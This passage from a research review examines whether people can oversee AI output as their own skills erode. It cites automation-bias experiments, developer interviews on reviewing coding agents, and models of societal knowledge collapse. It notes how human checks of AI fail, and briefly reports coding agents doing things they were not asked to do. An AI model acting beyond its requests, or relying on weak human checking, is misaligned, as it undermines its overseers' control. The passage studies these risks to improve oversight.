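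Blind people have also imitated sighted people better than sighted people have imitated blind people, perhaps because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives. In *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021), Arsal, Suss and colleagues used a stricter design in which blind and sighted people described how they cross a street, once truthfully and once posing as the other group. The results again suggested that people can pick up tacit knowledge through immersion. But these games test whether someone's answers sound right. An overseer has to notice when a plausible answer is wrong, which may be harder.

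Interactional expertise also depends on there being people who still do the work. Collins and Evans suggest that the language of a practice would decline or become distorted without regular contact with practitioners. A society might therefore manage with fewer practitioners, but it would still need some. If AI systems drafted every contract, overseers could still discuss contracts with the AI, but they would be learning their standards from the system they were meant to judge.

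### Depending on other people's knowledge

Most people already rely on knowledge they can't check. In his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics article with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment, so each had to trust the others. Hardwig concluded that it is often rational to believe something because an expert does, even without having the evidence. By this reasoning, a hospital director who can't read a scan can still oversee radiology responsibly by relying on good radiologists.

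But that kind of trust needs grounds, and Collins's newcomers show that reading an expert's answers may not provide them. Insiders often use information that isn't on the page. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, published a paper that claimed a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. It looked respectable enough to pass the automated screening of a website for physics papers almost twenty years later. When Collins asked physicists about it, he found that nobody else had read it, because they no longer trusted Weber's work. An outsider could have learned of this distrust only by talking to them.

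People can trust an AI system with a good track record in much the same way. But someone has to establish that record by checking its answers, and in Hardwig's example the chain of trust ended with physicists who had made the measurements. His argument shows only that most people can do without the relevant experience.

### When checking is easier than doing

Aristotle also thought that the person who makes something isn't always its best judge. In the *Politics* he wrote that a guest judges a feast better than the cook does. Similarly, film critics can judge films without having directed one. But while a guest can taste that the soup is too salty, they can't tell that it stood in a warm kitchen overnight. Users judge work well when they can notice its faults by using it, before those faults do much harm.

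Later in the *Politics*, Aristotle took a different view of music: he thought that people who have never played an instrument rarely become good judges of playing. He recommended that people learn to play when young and give it up once they can judge. If the same is true of other work, overseers need to have practised it once but needn't keep practising. Deskilling would then harm oversight less than never-skilling. Experiments can test whether experienced people catch more errors.

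For some tasks, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Suppose an AI system reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97. Someone looking for those factors by hand could divide by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. The checker needs no experience of finding factors, just as a person can run a computer program that checks a proof without being a mathematician.

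Now suppose the system reports that 8,641 has no factors except 1 and itself. This is true, but someone who checks it by the same method has to do all 24 divisions. It is much easier to confirm something the system has found than to confirm that there was nothing to find. Many checks of AI output are of the harder kind, such as confirming that a contract lacks a clause or that a scan shows no tumour. Experience helps a checker who can't search everywhere know where to look.

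To be easy to check, work must also have a clear standard of correctness, as multiplication does. But a program can pass every test and still delete a customer's files if nobody thought to test for that. People who have seen programs fail are more likely to know which tests to write.

Rousse and Scapini describe an accountant, whom they call Maya, who judged code she could not have written. Her restaurant company gave her three months to build a system for analysing revenue in software she had never used. ChatGPT wrote the code, and Maya compared the results with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She noticed when it returned figures for a whole year instead of the days she had asked for. Maya couldn't program, but she had fifteen years' experience of restaurant accounting and knew roughly what the answers should be.

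This is a single case that one of the paper's authors knew from his consulting work, and nobody counted the errors she missed. She could also check a result only when she had something to compare it with. A newcomer could make the same comparison, but might not know which figures to compare or notice that a total was far too high for a Tuesday.

### Tools as part of human thinking

The philosopher Andy Clark questions how much unaided judgement matters. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it counts as part of his mind. If tools can be part of human thinking, a person with an AI system may think better than before,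 and testing that person without it would be like testing an accountant without pen and paper.

"The Extended Mind", by Clark and Chalmers, counts a notebook as part of the mind of Otto, a man with memory loss, partly because he trusts it automatically. The argument is a good reason not to treat every loss of unaided skill as a loss of ability. It helps less with oversight, because an overseer must not trust the system under review in that way. An overseer could still rely on a different tool, such as a program that tests the system's results, if it doesn't share the system's faults.

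Hovd applies a similar idea to professional ethics. He argues that a soldier's virtues depend partly on military roles and institutions, and that technology is most likely to weaken those virtues by changing what the institution can do. On this view, an army could become worse at judging its weapons even if each officer remained as wise as before.

### Which AI decisions need an experienced judge

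How much experience an overseer needs therefore depends on the kind of output.

| AI output | How someone without experience can judge it | What that person may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number, or a proof that a computer can check | Run the check | Whether the system answered the right question |
| A route or a recipe | Try it | Harm that appears later |
| A summary of a report | Read the report | Little, with enough time |
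| Accounts, a contract or a large program | Compare it with earlier cases and ask practitioners | Omissions and unusual cases |
| A decision to attack a target or stop a treatment | Apply ordinary moral sense | What makes this case different |
| A forecast for the next ten years | Examine the reasoning and the system's past record | Much the same as an experienced judge |

A single piece of work can include several of these. In the contract that the World Economic Forum's lawyer reviews, a clerk can check the names and arithmetic, and a careful reader can compare the clauses with a standard list. But deciding whether the client should accept the risk of a supplier's bankruptcy takes someone who knows how such deals go wrong.

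Someone may be able to judge a contract without having drafted hundreds of them. Rousse and Scapini suggest that a novice accountant doesn't need to do every reconciliation by hand before working with AI, but does need enough first-hand training with a human mentor to sense when a figure looks wrong. They don't say how much training is enough, and a bank's accounts probably require more than a restaurant's.

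## Do experienced people catch more of a machine's mistakes?

Experienced people usually catch more of a machine's mistakes than beginners do, but they still miss many. In one experiment, the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating to fewer than half of the mammograms that a supposed AI system had rated wrongly. What people catch also depends on how much time they have and what they gain by checking. Almost no study has taken practice away from people and then counted the AI errors they miss, so the claim that deskilling makes oversight fail is mostly an inference.

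### Automation bias in the cockpit

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA measured two kinds of error that people make when automation goes wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, a lawyer might overlook a clause that an AI system left out. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, such as when a doctor accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis.

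Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots in a flight simulator. They made the automation fail silently at a few points in the flight, for example by mishandling a setting, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures (omission errors) although their instruments showed them. The error rate of around 55% that the World Economic Forum article cites comes from this line of research. It is the share of planted failures that pilots missed, not the share of all their decisions that were wrong, and such failures are rare on real flights.

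The pilots also received a false warning of an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Caution could explain this, since ignoring a real fire is worse than losing an engine. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions often "remembered" signs that had not been there, which suggests that some hadn't looked.

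The pilot study could not show how many of the failures people would have noticed without automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that could. Eighty students performed a simple flying task in which they kept a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button at certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

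The aid failed to flag 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave wrong instructions six times, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. But over all 100 events, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore improve overall performance while making people much worse at catching its mistakes.

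Lost skill can't explain these errors, because all the students had the same short training and those without the aid noticed nearly every event. Overrating the aid can't explain them either, because students guessed that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those with the aid seem to have stopped looking. Oversight can fail this way on the first day, before anyone has had time to lose skill.

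Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent people from missing a machine's mistakes. The students missed about 41% of the unannounced events, and the pilots, despite thousands of hours of flying, missed about 55% of the silent failures. The tasks were too different to show that pilots are worse than students at catching mistakes.

### Skill at the task

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer can identify them and do anything about them. They also list knowledge, skills, motivation and time among the things overseers need. Skill at the task, knowledge of how the AI system fails, or time and motive to check could therefore help an overseer catch errors.

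Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of experience in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
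|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the beginners. A hospital with a reliable AI system might therefore see little difference between its experts and its beginners until the system made a mistake.

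The experts still did much worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones. Only five experts took part, and they may have differed from the beginners in other ways, such as feeling freer to disagree with a machine. The moderately experienced radiologists did little better than the beginners, so it may take a lot of experience to be much better protected against a machine's mistakes.

Doctors also follow wrong advice from AI chatbots. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors qualified to diagnose patients. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged about 73%, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

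Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some questions correctly and give the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

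In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 46% of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 71% correctly when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

That 80% exaggerates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people often come up with on their own. A fairer measure is the fall in correct answers from 46% to 32%. If the chatbot made no difference on questions where people didn't consult it, its wrong answers led them to get about 27 fewer right for every 100 questions they asked it about. The outcome also doesn't show how much people thought, because someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

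Across the three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test had about 63% lower odds of accepting a wrong answer instead of correcting it. This supports the idea that people judge a machine's answer partly by comparing it with what they can work out themselves. But the test measured general reasoning ability rather than skill gained through practice, and the questions were puzzles that few people meet at work.

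Overseers also can't rely on their confidence to decide when to check. People with the chatbot were more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave measured confidence after each question and found no significant difference between questions the chatbot was set to answer correctly and those it was set to answer incorrectly.

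### Knowing how the AI system fails

Teaching people about automation bias has led them to follow fewer of a machine's wrong instructions (commission errors), but it did not make them better at noticing what the machine leaves out (omission errors). In a second experiment, Skitka told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must check them. A third group also learned that people tend to rely on such aids too much, and how this leads to both kinds of error. Students in this group followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check. The number of omission errors did not change significantly. This makes sense, because people have nothing to check when an instruction is missing.

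The doctors in Pakistan had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped, only that such training isn't enough.

Knowing that a particular AI system often invents legal cases might help an overseer more than knowing that AI systems make mistakes, because the overseer then knows where to look. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use AI agents to write code. Some had learned specific warning signs. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent began to do things he hadn't asked for. Others treated an unusually long run or conversation as a sign of trouble.

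People can gain this knowledge only by working with AI systems, so heavy use may make overseers better in one way and worse in another. But these interviews didn't measure how many errors the warning signs helped to catch. The knowledge may also go out of date when a new version of the system fails in different ways, though an understanding of the work itself is less affected.

### Time and a reason to check

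In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, pay and feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected, from 20% to 42%. Participants in one group earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they had been right. They also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's correct answers (92% instead of 88%), so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. This matters because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, human oversight can introduce errors of its own. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake but also reject every correct answer.

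The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Participants who learn that the chatbot was just wrong have a reason to doubt its next answer. Many overseers get no such signal. A missing contract clause, for example, may not matter until a supplier goes bankrupt years later. Even with both pay and feedback, participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers they received.

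A person's own sense of responsibility may reduce errors more than pressure from above. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. This pattern appeared only in a later analysis, though, and careful people may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Skitka also found that students who thought the automated aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors.

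Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles, with or without AI. When Shaw and Nave allowed only 30 seconds per question, accuracy without the chatbot fell from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on questions it was set to get wrong fell from 20% to 12%. Across all three experiments, people who received a wrong answer replaced it with the right one about 20% of the time, but only 6% under time pressure.

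The benefits of skill, knowledge and motive look surprisingly similar in size.

| Possible protection | Comparison | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | Very experienced and inexperienced radiologists | 26 percentage points more correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| Knowledge of automation bias | Students who learned about it and students told only that they could check | 21 points fewer wrong instructions followed |
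| Motive, with feedback | People with pay and feedback and people without | 22 points more wrong answers rejected |

The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the tasks, people and measures all differed. The evidence for skill is also weaker in one respect, because Dratsch and colleagues could not randomly assign radiologists' years of experience, as researchers can with training or payment.

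The effects of skill and motive also depend on each other, because to catch an error a person has to both check the work and recognise the fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an overseer checks 30% of an AI system's work and recognises 80% of the faults in what she checks, so she catches 24% of all faults. If she loses a quarter of her skill and recognises only 60%, she catches 18%. If she keeps her skill and checks twice as much, she catches 48%. When people rarely check, losing skill makes little difference in absolute terms, and getting them to check more can help far more than keeping them in practice. Losing skill matters most for conscientious overseers, who would otherwise have caught the error.

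### Developers who trust the plan

In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 13 of whom had been programming for at least seven years. The developers often used shortcuts to check an agent's work. Developers commonly work out a written plan with an agent before it starts, and several treated this plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, paying little attention to its intermediate steps. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked.

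Reading the plan takes much less time than reading the code, and it can expose a bad idea before the agent acts on it. But rereading a good plan won't show whether the agent has departed from it. One of the developers learned this when an agent he left alone made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one, which left the project inconsistent.

Other developers, interviewed for *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), knew about this problem and put most of their supervision into planning. One called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". The developers had agents question them about missing details, compared the plans of several agents to find weak assumptions, and kept the plan in view while the agent worked. This planning draws on experience, because someone has to know which details matter. It may prevent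 some errors, but it doesn't show whether the developer would notice the ones that remain.

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also relied on tests. If the code passed, they assumed it was correct, though several pointed out that this depends on how good the tests are. One argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. They would still need judgement, but for the tests instead of the code.

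Developers trusted agents more when they knew less. One had released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code looked fine, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go". His careful review couldn't make up for his lack of skill in the language, just as skill didn't help the pilots who failed to look at their instruments.

The interviews also suggest that not doing the work puts even people whose general skill is intact at a disadvantage. Developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own. One spent quite a long time working out where to change a font size. A programmer who writes code learns how it works, as well as keeping her skills in practice. When an agent writes it, she loses that familiarity immediately, much as Bainbridge's operators lost their feel for what the plant was doing.

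Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer approved every line of code for serious projects because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Others relaxed their checks for demonstrations and prototypes, where mistakes mattered less. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to review than long ones.

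Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews to argue that the ability to oversee AI diminishes, and Samir Passi worked on both papers. But the interviews can't show a decline, because the researchers spoke to each developer only once, had no group of beginners to compare them with and did not count missed errors. The developers may always have reviewed other people's code this way. The interviews are useful for learning how experienced people say they oversee agents, but they don't measure how well those people do it.

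### The missing experiment

Research on deskilling has mostly developed separately from research on automation bias. Deskilling researchers take the machine away and test what people can still do. The Polish colonoscopy study, for example, did not count how often doctors noticed that the AI had missed a growth. Automation-bias researchers make the machine fail while people are using it and count the errors they miss, but they usually test people only once and don't vary how much practice those people have had.

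Mitchell and colleagues treat the two sets of findings as steps in one process. That is plausible, because the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions. But a difference between experts and beginners doesn't show what happens to experts who stop practising. They may remain good judges, just as Aristotle thought people who had once played music could still judge it well.

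*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* distinguishes between overreliance, which includes accepting a wrong output, and overdependence, a long-term pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgement. The two can reinforce each other, but each can occur without the other. Skitka's students relied too much on an aid they had just started using. In principle, someone could also depend on an AI system for years, lose the skill it replaced and still check its work carefully.

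To test whether losing skill makes people miss more of an AI's errors, researchers would need people who are already competent at a task, such as reading scans. For six months or more, a randomly assigned half would keep doing the task themselves, while the other half would let an AI system do it. Everyone would then review the same AI output, containing planted errors, including omissions. The researchers would count both the errors people caught and the correct results they wrongly rejected. They would also test everyone without AI, to see whether those who had lost the most skill missed the most errors.

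Including a third group would help. They would spend the same months reviewing the AI system's work and learn afterwards which of its results were wrong. If they caught as many errors as people who kept doing the task themselves, reviewing with feedback would be a good substitute for practice. They might do better, because they would have learned how that system tends to fail.

A 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens comes closest to part of this design. They trained some volunteers to control a simulated moving system by hand and others only to watch an autopilot control it. When both groups later watched the autopilot, those who had practised by hand were better at noticing when the system began to behave differently. The result supports the claim that doing a task teaches people to judge a machine that does it. But the task was a simple laboratory one, and the volunteers who only watched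 had never gained the skill, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people lose it.

The full experiment would be expensive, and few hospitals would let half their doctors stop practising for six months to run it. But many workplaces are already making this change for other reasons. If an employer introduced AI to its departments in random order, researchers could compare the departments that got it earlier with those that got it later. They could plant the errors in recorded scans or old contracts, so that missing one would harm nobody.

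## Can a whole society lose a skill and be unable to recover it?

Societies have lost skills before, and in the best-documented modern cases they recovered them, though recovery was slow and costly. No society is known to have permanently lost a skill to AI, but AI hasn't been widely used for long enough to tell whether that will happen. Several mathematical models from 2026 show how a society could become trapped in dependence on AI. They make each step of the argument explicit, but they all rely on untested assumptions.

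A person who forgets a skill can usually relearn it from somebody who still has it. A society fails to recover a skill only if its teachers have lost it too and the shared knowledge of it is gone, or if people could relearn it but see no reason to.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the idea that a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. Someone investing her savings needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds behave, and knowledge of her own situation, such as how soon she will need the money. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary by the Stone Center, which published the paper, notes that people usually learn both at the same time and add to general knowledge as they do so.

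For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own program and can then explain the fix on a public website, which mostly benefits other people. In the model, people make an effort only for their own benefit, so accurate AI advice can start a spiral.

1. An AI system tells people what to do in their own situation. They gain less by working it out themselves, so they make less effort.
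2. People who make less effort add less to general knowledge. Some of what they already know goes out of date as the world changes, so the shared stock shrinks.
3. With less general knowledge, people gain less from studying their own situation, so they make even less effort.

The third step follows from the assumption that knowledge of one's own situation is useless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it. Everyone in the model acts sensibly and makes better decisions at first, but nobody considers what other people lose.

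How far the spiral goes depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when the return to it falls. If the elasticity is 1, a 10% fall in the return reduces effort by 10%. If it is 4, the same fall reduces effort by about 34%. A society with little knowledge left keeps sliding back to none only if the elasticity is above 4.

The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to maintain a nearly exhausted stock of knowledge. When such a stock halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter of the effort. If the elasticity is 2, people make half as much effort and the stock recovers, but if it is 6, they make an eighth as much and the stock shrinks further. This assumes that halving effort halves what a person adds to general knowledge. If it cut that contribution to a quarter, an elasticity above 2 would be enough for a trap.

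Above the critical elasticity, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is moderately accurate, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps it, while one that starts below a tipping point loses it all. Beyond a certain accuracy, every society loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at the start. At lower elasticities there is no trap, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, which approaches zero as the advice approaches perfect accuracy.

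*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on. A value of 4 would be high. Most estimates of how working hours respond to wages are below 1, although deciding how much to learn differs from deciding how long to work. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards make effort less elastic. Medical students, for example, have to train for years whether or not an AI system could answer their questions.

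The critique also disputes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to let AI produce it, and general knowledge then never falls to zero. They find the extension most realistic where a computer can check the results, as in games, proofs and the search for faster algorithms. AI systems already make discoveries in these fields. Without such checks, AI systems that learn from their own output may just repeat their errors. Even in the extension, more accurate personal advice reduces general knowledge, but the loss may be small if AI systems discover a lot.

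As early evidence, Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies of two websites. Programmers have asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow since they began asking chatbots for help. People also read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These studies support the second step of the spiral, but they measure activity rather than knowledge. Little knowledge was lost if somebody had already answered most of the missing questions.

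According to the Stone Center, a society near the tipping point would first need a temporary ban on AI agents, to rebuild its knowledge, and then a permanent cap on their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible. The cap would also be hard to set correctly, because the best level of accuracy can be close to the level that makes collapse inevitable. It is more than 80% of that level in the version of the model where a trap exists and people share knowledge very widely.

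### Experts who go on teaching

The literary scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in this model are all alike and that each generation makes one decision about effort and then disappears. In real societies generations overlap, and some older people devote themselves to preserving and passing on what they know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers. In every human population that anthropologists have studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age, and they still help younger relatives survive. A senior surgeon who trains others for the sake of her reputation or her students won't stop because AI gives good advice on individual patients.

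Adding such people to the model has the same effect as adding discoveries by AI, because some knowledge flows in even when everyone else stops making an effort. By the model's equation, if these experts add 1% of the largest possible stock in each period, the stock settles at almost 10% of that maximum. Robbins is therefore right that a few dedicated experts would prevent total collapse, but they would not prevent a severe loss. If AI does the work that novices learn from, fewer novices will become such experts, and there will be fewer of them a generation later.

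### Fewer places with the best teachers

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how skills pass from experts to novices. Each person is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. Every working expert needs several people to do routine tasks, and machines can do some, but not all, of these tasks. A novice who works beside an expert picks up that expert's skill, including the tacit part. Skills improve over time because the best experts each train several successors, while the weakest can't afford to hire anyone.

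Now suppose machines take over more of the routine work. The best experts need fewer novices, and the novices they no longer hire go to work for weaker experts, who can now afford to run a business. These novices learn less and later pass on less. This can happen even if the total number of entry-level jobs stays the same, so it might not be visible from employment figures alone.

In Ide's numerical example, each expert needs 1.2 novices instead of 1.7. Output rises by 68% immediately, but its growth per period falls from about 30% to about 10%. By the third period, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines, and the gap then widens. The discount rate in the example suggests that a period lasts about ten years, so people would benefit for nearly thirty years before noticing the loss.

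Ambitious novices would pay to train with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow the money, because a bank can't repossess know-how if they default. All they can offer is to work for very low wages. Machines that do the same work make this offer less valuable, so experts stop taking on trainees whose later contribution would have been worth more than the machines save.

In this model, however, skills improve more slowly than they could have, but nobody gets worse at anything, which is a much milder outcome than collapse. Skill growth stops only if each expert needs no more than one novice. It could speed up if automation let the best experts run more projects and so take on more trainees, or if new technology created new work for novices.

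Ide cites American research in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. But researchers in Denmark found little effect on earnings, although many people there use chatbots at work. The model's prediction depends on which experts the displaced juniors end up working with, and none of this research tracks that.

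### Why people might not go back

Even if some people keep a skill, the rest may not return to it. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who decide again and again whether to use AI. In the simplest version, someone who works without AI earns an amount equal to their skill, *s*, which runs from 0 for no skill to 1 for full expertise. Anyone who uses AI earns a fixed benefit, *b*, whatever their skill. Skill changes with practice according to two equations:

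- Without AI: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
- With AI: ds/dt = −λs

Suppose people reconsider their choice about once a week and skill adjusts over about five weeks, so the speed at which skill adjusts, λ, is 0.2 per week. A week of practice then restores about 18% of the missing skill, and a week of relying on AI removes about 18% of the remaining skill. Lambiotte compares the two speeds with a ratio, ρ, which is 0.4 here. A low ρ means people reconsider often compared with the time it takes to relearn the skill.

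When people reconsider, they look at how much a randomly chosen person earns and are more likely to copy someone who earns more. If everybody is an expert, the first person to try AI earns *b* while the others earn 1, so AI spreads only if *b* is greater than 1.

Going back is harder because, if everybody depends on AI and has no skill left, the first person to stop using it gains almost nothing at first. Their skill is 0.18 after one week, 0.33 after two and 0.63 after five, but they may return to AI before then. Independent work spreads only if the average skill of people who stop using AI, over the time they hold out, is greater than *b*. With ρ at 0.4, this requires *b* to be below 0.32.

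| Benefit of AI (*b*) | If everyone starts as an expert | If everyone starts dependent on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | They adopt AI | They keep using AI |
| Between 0.32 and 1 | They keep working without AI | They keep using AI |
| Below 0.32 | They keep working without AI | They return to working without AI |

In the middle range, what a society does depends on its history, so a temporary rise in *b*, perhaps because AI companies cut prices for a while, can have a permanent effect. To simulate this, Lambiotte added a 2% chance that people choose at random when they reconsider, so that somebody always tries the other option. This moves the two thresholds to 0.82 and 0.48. He then temporarily raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2. When the rise lasted 15 weeks, people always went back to working without AI, but when it lasted 17 weeks or more, most were still using AI almost eight years later. They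 earned 0.6, down from nearly 1 when they were experts.

But these people could recover. Anyone who practised for just under five weeks would regain a skill of 0.6 and soon earn more than the AI users. They stay dependent because they copy whoever currently earns more and never plan ahead. An employer could end their dependence by paying for a short course. Real employers plan ahead to some extent, although AccComp, the accounting firm that forgot how to record depreciation, did not.

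Skills that take years to learn would be harder to recover. If people reconsidered every month whether to relearn a skill, and relearning it took about five years, ρ would be about 0.03. They would then relearn it only if AI-assisted work were worth just 3% or so of an expert's. Few employers would pay for a five-year course without a pressing reason.

These thresholds depend on how fast people relearn. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, the threshold for going back rose from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster forgetting left the thresholds unchanged but shortened the temporary rise needed to trap people, from about 37 weeks at the slowest rate he tried to 11 at the fastest. Most studies of AI and skill measure how much people lose and provide little evidence on how fast they can regain it, though that speed matters more for whether a society can go back.

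It also matters who still has the skill. In one set of simulations, 70% of people used AI and the average skill was always 0.6. Society returned to independent work when a large share of the people who worked without AI were skilled, but became fully dependent when AI users had most of the skill. Skill counted about three times as much if the person who had it was still practising. A national average, such as a PISA score, therefore can't show how close a society is to being trapped in dependence.

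These results assume that skill adds nothing to AI-assisted work, so a beginner with AI earns as much as an expert with AI. That doesn't fit the mammogram experiment, in which the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. When Lambiotte tested a version in which each point of skill added 0.4 points to an AI user's earnings, the range of *b* in which people could become trapped shrank from 0.24 to 0.05. Dependence is therefore easiest to reverse where experts still improve on the AI's work, as long as somebody notices the improvement and pays for it. If nobody notices the errors an expert would have caught, her skill earns her nothing extra, as the original version assumes.

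*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model, developed independently, and adds a force that works against dependence. AI-assisted essays and designs tend to resemble one another, so they lose value as more people use AI. In the paper's main example, where AI users can lose all their skill, AI use takes over once its benefit reaches about 0.93, and people don't go back until the benefit falls to about 0.33. The same equations produce no trap if AI users always keep at least three-quarters of their skill, because the loss of originality then outweighs the loss of skill.

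Real people may well keep that much. The airline pilots who had mostly stopped navigating by radio beacon still tuned the beacon correctly and flew to it, although many made mistakes afterwards. No study has followed professionals long enough to find out where the loss levels off, so nobody knows yet whether the trap in these models exists in practice.

Frigerio and colleagues also found that if AI companies made their systems' output more varied, each user's work would be more original, but dependence would become harder to reverse. They found that if people rarely change their habits, society is less likely to get stuck in dependence but more likely to split into highly skilled people who work alone and unskilled people who depend on AI. Such a split could help oversight by preserving a group of specialists, though it would also increase inequality.

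### A threshold that AI has already passed

The most alarming prediction comes from Park and colleagues, whose model produces a sudden collapse in human skill once AI becomes good enough. It has two equations:

- dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD
- dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here *H* is human skill, *D* is the share of tasks that people hand to AI, and *K* is the AI's ability. All three run from 0 to 1. In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do, and faster if they already have some skill. They forget at rate β as they hand tasks over. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people who have lost all their skill start learning again. In the second equation, people hand over more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others do the same (δ). D̄ is the average share people hand over.

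Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people at different levels of *K*. Skill stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at *K* = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They call 0.85 the critical threshold because skill fell most steeply near it. The threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they changed other settings. The sharp drop appears when chance events in the simulation push people into dependence. The equations alone produce no such drop below *K* = 1, because a fully skilled society that hands nothing over can stay that way.

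Park and colleagues fitted their model to real data by estimating the forgetting rate, β, from one figure in each of four fields. For example, the Polish doctors' detection rate fell by 21% in 12 weeks, which gives a β of 0.02 per week. But some value of β will always fit a single figure perfectly, whether or not the model is right, as the paper acknowledges. The Japanese doctors, who showed no decline over three years, would have given a rate of about zero.

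Some of the four figures don't measure forgetting. The Turkish pupils who practised with a plain chatbot did worse because they had learned less. The figure for pilots comes from a single test, and the figure for satellite navigation comes from a correlation.

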